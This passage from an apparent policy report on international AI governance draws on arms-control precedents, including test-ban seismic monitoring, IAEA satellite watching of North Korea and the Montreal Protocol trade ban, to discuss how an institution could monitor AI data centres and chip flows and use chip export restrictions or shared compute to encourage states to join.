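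Leaks can reveal a building's purpose, which a photograph often can't, but people who leak usually have aims of their own. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the group that exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 wanted to overthrow the Iranian government. That motive was a reason to check the group's claim rather than ignore it, and when IAEA inspectors investigated, they found that Iran had broken its obligations.

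Harm that crosses a border also leaves evidence, because a victim can examine its own computers after an AI system attacks them, but this evidence comes too late if the attack is catastrophic.

### From a signal to a public finding

Most odd signals have innocent explanations. Suppose an institution watches 1,000 data centres, five of which are secretly doing something dangerous. Its analysts flag 90% of the dangerous sites and wrongly flag 2% of the others. They will flag about 24 sites, of which only 18% are dangerous. If they then run a second, equally accurate check on those sites, and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 91% of the sites flagged twice will be dangerous. A second analyst looking at the same photograph is not an independent check, because both analysts might misread the same shadow.

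An institution could go from a signal to a public finding in seven steps:

1. Record what is normal at each site, so that changes stand out.
2. Publish what the sensors can and cannot detect.
3. Compare a suspicious signal with a different kind of evidence, such as trade records after a satellite photograph.
4. Save the evidence, then ask the outsider for an explanation by a fixed date.
5. Ask reviewers who did not collect the evidence to look for innocent explanations.
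6. Publish the observations separately from the conclusion, and say how confident the institution is in each.
7. Correct the finding publicly if it turns out to be wrong.

The fourth step can be useful even with a hostile government, because suspicions can be badly wrong. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a hill at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let an American team visit the next year, during talks that also brought it food aid, and the team found empty tunnels.

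### The institution's own sensors or its members' intelligence

Governments with spy satellites and informants often know far more than an international institution, and they sometimes share what they know. In 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its board members satellite photographs of two sites at Yongbyon that North Korea appeared to have disguised. The agency's own sample analysis had already shown that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent, so the photographs supported a suspicion that the agency could defend with its own evidence.

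Ten years later, the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. They were forgeries, and one letter bore the name of a minister who had left office about a decade before its date. An institution that repeated the claim without checking it would have helped justify a war with false evidence.

The safest approach is for the institution to let members suggest where to look, but publish only what it can support with evidence it is free to show. Running its own sensors costs money (the test-ban organisation spends roughly $130 million a year), but it lets the accused country examine the same data as the accuser. Commercial satellite images have made independent evidence much cheaper to obtain than it was in 1993.

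### How the test-ban network caught North Korea

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion. It dates from 1996 but is not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

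The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has built most of its monitoring network anyway. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). By February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities had been certified. Of the planned stations, 170 measure ground tremors, 11 listen for sound in the oceans, 60 listen for very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 test the air for radioactivity.

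North Korea never agreed to this monitoring, but seismic waves from its nuclear tests cross its borders. More than 20 of the network's seismic stations detected the first test, in October 2006, although only 60% of the system was working. Two weeks later, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 km away, picked up xenon-133, a radioactive gas that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* records that member states had data on the February 2013 test before North Korea announced it, and that over 100 facilities registered the largest test, in September 2017.

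Sixty-one stations registered North Korea's May 2009 test, but CTBTO scientists found no radioactivity afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea contained over 99.9% of the radioactive material, whether through skill, luck or a better-suited bomb. It also mentions the possibility that the event was a conventional explosion meant to look nuclear. This was unlikely, because it would have taken thousands of tonnes of explosives, but the sensors alone could not rule it out. Inspectors on the ground might have done so, but the CTBTO cannot send any until the treaty enters into force.

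The CTBTO relies on neighbouring countries to watch an outsider. Stations in Japan and Russia detected the xenon from the 2013 test. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia still runs all 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, despite revoking its ratification.

### The dispute over a Chinese test

In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Floyd responded in a CTBTO statement (2025) that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". This was too strong, because the network can miss small explosions. Its designers aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and it can now detect about 500 tonnes anywhere, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd told Kommersant that this limit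 would probably fall further but never come close to zero.

On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) replied the same day, giving its network's 500-tonne detection limit but adding that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. A Chinese ambassador soon cited this finding in his country's defence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

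On 17 February the United States gave more details, including a magnitude of 2.75 and a detection at a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site. A second CTBTO statement then said the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, calls the change puzzling and raises the question of whether the CTBTO and Washington had been in contact. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but many readers must have taken the first to mean that nothing had happened. If the CTBTO had said at the start that it could not judge explosions this small, China would have had less to quote.

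Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR, who examined the signal independently, found that its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves. Explosions produce this pattern, but so can earthquakes, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR's head of seismology said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" either way.

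The United States claimed that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 report by the American National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt had made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In rock like that at Lop Nur, an explosion would look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-tonne test would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes, far below the network's global detection limit. Seismologists can detect explosions of a few tonnes at some known test sites by comparing new signals with old ones, so the global limit understates what they can detect at the most suspicious places.

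Tests below the limit can still be useful to a weapons programme. Liang says explosions under 100 tonnes can help with safety and simple low-yield bombs, and those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help improve more advanced designs. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

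### North Korea from orbit

IAEA inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 to monitor a shutdown at Yongbyon, but the government expelled them again in April 2009. The agency has since watched from outside, using satellite images and public sources.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can learn a lot from satellite images and published photographs. North Korea began constructing a two-storey building at Yongbyon in December 2024 and had completed the outer shell by May 2025. It then connected the building to the power supply and added backup generators and six cooling units, according to Benin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l’AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d’enrichissement d’uranium à Yongbyon*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that the building resembled a known uranium enrichment plant at Kangson. In June 2026 state media published photographs of Kim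 Jong Un among centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency matched these with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. It had room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*.

The agency could not determine how many of the 28 cascades were complete or how intensively North Korea was using them. Satellite images cannot measure how far the uranium has been enriched, and they may miss a plant inside a mountain or an ordinary warehouse. The best evidence about the new plant was photographs that North Korea chose to publish, presumably to look strong. A government that wants to look stronger than it is could stage such photographs.

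This monitoring has not restrained North Korea, even alongside heavy UN sanctions. In November 2026 Grossi reported another extension at Yongbyon (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). Such reports help other governments plan their defences and argue about a shared set of facts, but they have failed if their purpose was to stop the programme.

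### Syria before and after it joined

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons if any member state asks. Governments created this mechanism in the late 1980s. It draws on experts and laboratories that states have nominated, and has no permanent inspectors.

In March 2013 Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it was a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas. That month its government asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. Britain and France then asked him to investigate other attacks. Syria resisted this wider inquiry for months, and the investigators did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburb of Ghouta, a short drive from the investigators' hotel.

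The investigators reached Ghouta within a week, after a sniper had shot at one of their cars. They took blood, soil and fragments of rockets, and on 16 September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. Their mandate did not let them say who was responsible, but they published the directions from which some rockets had come, and outside analysts used these to argue that government forces had fired the rockets.

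Syria had joined the convention under the threat of American air strikes two days before that report appeared, so the report did not cause it to join, although the investigators' presence had made the attack much harder to deny. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by early 2016 other countries had helped to destroy them, which satellite surveillance could not have achieved.

But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, kept finding traces that Syria could not explain, and Syria amended its declaration repeatedly without settling their doubts. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible. The organisation's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors gained access to undeclared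 sites only after the government fell in December 2024.

An AI institution could keep a list of experts ready to travel, as the UN Secretary-General does. It should also let non-members request investigations. Syria requested a chemical weapons investigation, hoping that the inspectors would blame its enemies.

### Inside a convention without inspectors

The Soviet Union got much further with its deception about biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government created a civilian organisation called Biopreparat soon after signing the convention, and used it to hide weapons work among ordinary drug and vaccine research.

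In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. An American-led team later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

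Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect business secrets. The technology also made inspection harder because, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An institution should therefore watch the members it cannot inspect about as carefully as it watches outsiders.

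### What data centres reveal about AI

AI data centres are easier to see than germ laboratories, and their owners often advertise them. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its analysts look at cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They can estimate a site's power from its cooling, and then how many chips it could run.

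An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so an analyst who guesses the wrong chip could easily misjudge the site's computing power by a factor of two.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | When construction began, and roughly how much power the site can use | Which chips are inside |
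| Electricity records | Whether the site is running | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Chip sales | How many chips a country bought | Smuggled, resold and home-made chips |
| Papers and published models | Methods and abilities that the developer chose to reveal | Everything it kept secret |

Chip sales are a useful check because few companies make the parts. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. If a country has bought far more chips than its known data centres could hold, some may be in storage, on their way to another country or in a hidden cluster. Smuggling makes the count less reliable. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were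 smuggled into China in 2024.

A MIRI researcher guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring even under an agreement with inspections. The number would presumably be higher in a country that admits no inspectors. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. Such a cluster would need only 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre.

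The purpose of a training run is even harder to see from outside. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem in nuclear arms control, where two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside but only one was banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable instrument can detect whether a data centre is training a dangerous model.

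Better algorithms also let a programme use less hardware, which leaves less for a watcher to find. MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Those chips would draw about as much electricity as ten kettles. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computation when they answer.

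Programmes that use stolen or published models are the hardest to watch. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight recent AI chips, and satellites will not find one server. Institutions can test published models to learn what such a programme could do, but for stolen models they depend mostly on leaks and on victims reporting attacks.

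Watching data centres is most useful against a government or large company that is building new ones. Construction usually takes a year or more, so other governments get some warning before the chips are running.

### Does better monitoring expose too many secrets?

An institution needs access to see how the chips are being used, and that access reveals secrets. Daley builds on an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because inspections that reassure one side also reveal the other side's weaknesses. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the run itself. A rival could learn from the answers how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory works.

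More sensitive tools can make this worse. With good enough analysis, even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal when a laboratory is about to finish a new model. Fearing this, the laboratory's government hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley concludes that better monitoring can make agreement harder to reach.

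One possible reply is to check compliance without exposing secrets. Inspectors used the neutron measurements to identify which missile they were looking at without seeing inside the warhead. For AI, special hardware might prove that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the method or the data. Daley supports this approach but admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined government. He wants rival countries to test such tools together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

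The MIRI researcher replies that governments would accept very invasive inspections if they thought AI might kill everyone. This is probably true, but convincing them of the danger is the hardest part. Daley notes that a country expecting a permanent advantage from winning the race has little reason to give its rivals any warning.

The argument has less force against watching from outside, since a non-member cannot withdraw access that it never granted. It might agree to a narrow official check if foreign analysts were already drawing alarming conclusions from its power use and hiring. But the watchers also need to protect their methods. In 1995 American diplomats confronted India with satellite evidence that it was preparing a nuclear test. India held off, but its officials learned what had given them away. They hid their preparations much better in 1998, and the tests that May surprised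 American intelligence.

An institution that publishes all the evidence behind a finding also teaches outsiders what to hide. It can instead show the most revealing evidence only to a few reviewers, preferably from countries that distrust one another, as with the dangerous details in a hazard assessment.

### Testing the watchers

An institution can test how well its monitoring works before it has to rely on it. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) describes a CTBTO exercise in Namibia in November 2026 that involved about 250 experts. The organisers planted evidence of an imaginary nuclear test, and a team of inspectors tried to find it.

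For AI, a member state could quietly set up a 15-megawatt cluster and see how long the institution's analysts took to notice. If they needed eight months and a dangerous training run would take three, the institution should not promise anyone a warning. It should also count how often journalists and private analysts detect activity before it does. With the latest extension at Yongbyon, private analysts reported upgrades in September, about two months before Grossi told his board (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*).

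## Rewarding entry and restricting trade with states outside

Trade and aid can sometimes give an outsider a reason to stop what it is doing, which even good monitoring seldom does. An institution's members can offer something valuable to states that join, refuse to sell something valuable to states that don't, or both.

### Why a state stays out

A government can believe that reckless AI is dangerous and still choose to free-ride on an agreement against it instead of joining. If member countries restrain their laboratories, that government is safer even if it does not restrain its own, and it keeps the profits and military advantages that members give up.

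Suppose ten similar states are deciding whether to join a safety agreement. (The numbers are invented.) Each member loses 7 units through its own restraint but gives every state, including itself and those outside, 2 units of safety. Joining therefore leaves a state 5 units worse off whatever the others do. No state joins, although each would be 13 units better off if all ten did. Now suppose that members also refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, and that each outsider loses 1 unit for every state that has joined.

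| Other states that have joined | Stay out, no trade restriction | Stay out, with trade restriction | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 13 |

With the restriction, a state does better by joining once six others have joined. An agreement with two or three members would probably fall apart, while one with seven would attract the remaining three. Negotiators can avoid the unstable early stage by having the agreement take effect only when seven states have ratified it. They can also reward states for joining. A benefit worth 3 units to each member lowers the threshold from six other members to three.

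The example makes trade restrictions look more effective than they are, because it assumes that members lose nothing by refusing to trade and that all states matter equally. Six countries that make no chips cannot threaten a chip embargo. If the outsider is the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, an embargo would mainly hurt the members.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

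The best-known exchange of this kind is the core bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing Klein and Patrick, describes how countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology under IAEA inspection.

The IAEA's own technical cooperation programme spends roughly €100 million a year in about 150 countries, mostly on work that has little to do with power stations, such as radiotherapy for cancer, crop breeding and groundwater studies. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly from its main island by releasing sterilised males. Governments value this work, but any IAEA member qualifies for it, whether or not it has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, which has not joined, has received a good deal of assistance.

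For its first two decades, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let non-parties buy nuclear goods on easier terms than parties. Exporters had to ensure that what they sold was under inspection, but most did not require inspections of the buyer's other facilities. A non-party therefore had to open only its imports to inspectors, while a party had to open all its nuclear material. Exporters closed most of this gap in 1992 through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

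Specific offers from a supplier brought some states into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975, when it wanted a Canadian reactor and both Canada and the United States were pressing it to join. North Korea joined in 1985 because the Soviet Union required it to do so before selling it power reactors. The Soviet Union never delivered them, and North Korea made plutonium for bombs in a reactor of its own.

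It is much harder to show that the general promise of technology drew in the other parties. Most of them had no weapons programme to give up, and joining gave them some reassurance about their neighbours. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A state could reasonably conclude that it would get more technology by aligning itself with a supplier than by signing the treaty.

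*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another explanation from Boudreaux, that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, access to nuclear technology made the treaty easier to accept, but pressure from Washington and Moscow mattered more. The two leading AI powers have not yet reached a similar understanding.

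Some of the assistance may also have helped countries build weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received more IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the making and handling of reactor fuel. The help may not have caused this, because states that already wanted weapons may have asked for more of it. Even so, an institution that gives away technology should expect the most dangerous applicants to be among those who want it most.

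### Offering members compute or safe AI

Several proposals would offer AI on similar terms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. States might get access in return for stricter regulation at home or limits on military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint research project that every state could join, with economic benefits even for members without access to the internal research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares a shared computing cluster to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members split the cost of equipment that few could afford alone.

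*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) considers sharing compute and other resources, access to finished systems, or money, and notes that an institution could make any of these conditional on compliance with safety protocols. It also warns that sharing may give more actors dangerous capabilities or intensify the race between developers.

The risk created by offering AI resources to new members depends largely on whether the institution can withdraw them. If a member uses a model over the internet, the provider can watch for misuse and cut off access. Chips already delivered to a country stay there if its government later leaves, and nobody can recall a model's parameters once they have been shared. A reasonable compromise is to keep the chips in a few well-guarded data centres and let members use them remotely. *The Open-Weight Paradox*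 proposes that serious violators lose access to such shared pools. The operators would still have to check what members were running, and it is difficult to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one.

The safer offers are also less tempting. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefit sharing may be redundant if the market spreads AI anyway, and people in most countries can already use the main chatbots. Outsiders can also download open-weight models that are only some months behind the leading models. To attract anyone, an institution would have to offer something scarce, such as a large allocation of compute for a national university system.

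Institutions could also reward entry with money. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Such funds would not sway the United States or China, and even a poor country may see the offer as a threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use the benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests, which becomes easier once a country's hospitals depend on AI services they supply.

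### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The strongest precedent for restricting trade with outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and the cleaning of electronics. Parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided this was impractical because customs officers could not tell whether CFCs had been used. An AI agreement would have the same trouble with software written by a forbidden model.

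The negotiators also made sure that the first states to ratify would not be bound alone. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. It started in January 1989 with about 30 parties. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban clearly influenced some states outside it. South Korea exported cars and electronics, and joined in 1992 partly to protect those exports. Taiwan could not join but followed the rules to avoid the trade restrictions.

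China and India wanted money to join the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to phase out the chemicals.

Substitutes for CFCs made the Montreal Protocol much cheaper than most people had expected. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, would be worth over $1 trillion even if no other country acted, so the United States had little reason to free-ride.

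The ban, the fund and the substitutes arrived within a few years of one another, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Scott Barrett argues that the threat of trade restrictions was essential, and that parties rarely had to carry it out because almost everyone joined. That seems right for exporters like South Korea. But the ban alone probably would not have brought in China and India, which had huge home markets, and the ban and the fund together would have achieved much less if refrigerators had needed CFCs. States that gave up CFCs got refrigerators that worked about as well. The most capable AI has no comparable substitute, at least in the view of the governments racing to build it.

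### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus examined how large a trade penalty would have to be to overcome free-riding. In his model, each of 15 regions joins a climate agreement only if doing so is in its own economic interest. Members adopt a minimum price on carbon dioxide and charge the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs up to 10%.

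A club that requires more of its members has to penalise outsiders more heavily. With no tariff on outsiders, the climate agreement attracted almost no regions. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50 the tariff had to be noticeably higher, and at $100 even a 10% tariff left most regions outside.

A similar calculation for AI is discouraging. American exports equal about 11% of national income. If every other country joined a safety club and charged a 10% tariff on American goods, the United States would lose at most about 1.1% of its income. A government that expected unrestricted AI to add even 2% to national income would stay out of the club.

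Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because governments would first change trade law to allow the tariffs. A tariff can make the countries that impose it slightly richer, since it brings in revenue and pushes down the price of imports. Members that refuse to export chips, however, lose sales, so they are more tempted to cheat.

### The narrow points in the chip supply chain

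Chips are still the most promising thing to withhold, because very few companies can make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each nuclear-related good that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
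| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Chemicals and equipment for coating the silicon | Several specialised firms | Mostly Japan |
| Manufacturing the processors | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Belfield proposes using this concentration in a "Secure Chips Agreement". The participating governments would first register the most advanced chips, then audit the companies that handle them, and later require security features in the hardware, such as a way to verify a chip's location. In the last phase, they would sell chips in large quantities only to states that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safety rules. A state that was cut off could buy again once it complied.

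The agreement would need only a handful of governments to start, and it would not affect ordinary electronics, since it covers roughly one in 400,000 of all chips made. These chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state outside the agreement could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield concedes that the scheme would allow some countries a dangerous capability and deny it to others, which is also a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

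### The American rule of November 2026

Today's chip restrictions are American, and the United States shares neither the decisions nor the criteria with an international agency. Since October 2022 it has limited sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, such as Malaysia. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced a rule to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through such "remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

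The rule took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 100 days, that many chips could do roughly an eighth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

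BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer between two buildings. The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre must get American permission before it starts giving such customers more compute than the limit allows. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre will not say who its customers are, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

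All advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is a US-based company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved organisations.

The rule may well reduce catastrophic risk by limiting the compute of developers that no foreign regulator can inspect. But it treats companies according to where they are headquartered, regardless of how carefully they work. A Chinese laboratory that adopted every available safety test would still need a licence, while an American one with poor safeguards could take chips to Singapore if it filed monthly reports. The rule also removed a control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, which the government had never enforced. BIS says that the United States wants other countries to adopt American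 technology. Commercial and military advantage are at least as important to this policy as safety.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, looks more like a club that gives its members benefits. It began in December 2025 with a declaration in favour of trusted suppliers and against "coercive dependencies", which mostly means dependence on China. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration does not bind its signatories like a treaty, and that Taiwan takes part without signing. The coalition had 24 member countries by late June 2026, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026).

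The benefits of joining Pax Silica are mainly economic. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the United States has promised $50 million for an application that speeds AI goods through customs, and a training programme with Stanford University. The founding declaration, reproduced in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, mentions "trustworthy systems" but contains no request for members to test models or license laboratories.

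In June, 35 countries also signed an AI declaration under Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This makes Pax Silica an odd model for reducing catastrophic risk, since a government that wants its benefits has some reason to regulate AI less.

The coalition contains most of the countries that a chip agreement would need. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers have called it a "club" whose members could enforce controls at chokepoints in the supply chain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration that ten members signed on 15 November and lists five proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience. That group could suggest that members sell large clusters only to countries whose regulators receive advance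 notice of dangerous training runs. The current US government's views make this unlikely, but a later government would not have to build a coalition from scratch.

Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the November declaration on the same day that BIS announced new licence requirements for both. Israel also signed, but according to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule, which will disrupt any that lack separate approval. If a club's strongest member can restrict its partners without asking them, other states will put less trust in the benefits it promises for joining.

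### Smuggling and home-grown chips

China's position in late 2026 shows that chip restrictions are effective but limited. After four years of controls, China has far less compute than the United States, but its models are not far behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models lead by about seven months.

Smuggling explains some of this, but estimates of its scale are too uncertain to show how much. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which is roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each.

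Buyers can also evade trade restrictions by ordering chips through front companies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei, China's leading chip designer, because intermediaries had placed the orders. The November 2026 rule tightens the checks that manufacturers must make on such customers. Malaysia has announced that it will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

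China is also building its own supply. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it began selling widely in 2025, is on paper about 80% as fast as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Chinese factories have no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they struggle to make the best chips in large numbers. Chris McGuire, a former American official who supports the controls, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's chips made in 2026 would provide about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. That month Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project expected that to take until about 2030.

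Belfield thought in 2024 that a Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away". Decades now looks too long, but the need for the November rule suggests that Chinese companies were still far short of good domestic chips. They would have little reason to rent so many American chips abroad if they could buy enough good ones at home.

Trade restrictions speed up China's effort to make its own chips by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a home market. They also push laboratories to find methods that need less compute, which makes their programmes harder to monitor. Once China can supply itself, an institution can no longer offer it chips in return for safety measures, and other outsiders may buy from China.

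The black-market price of a banned chip is a useful sign of how well the restriction is working. If the chip costs only 10% more in Shenzhen than in Singapore, smugglers are supplying the market easily. A falling price might mean that smuggling has become easier or that buyers have switched to Huawei's chips.

### Retaliation

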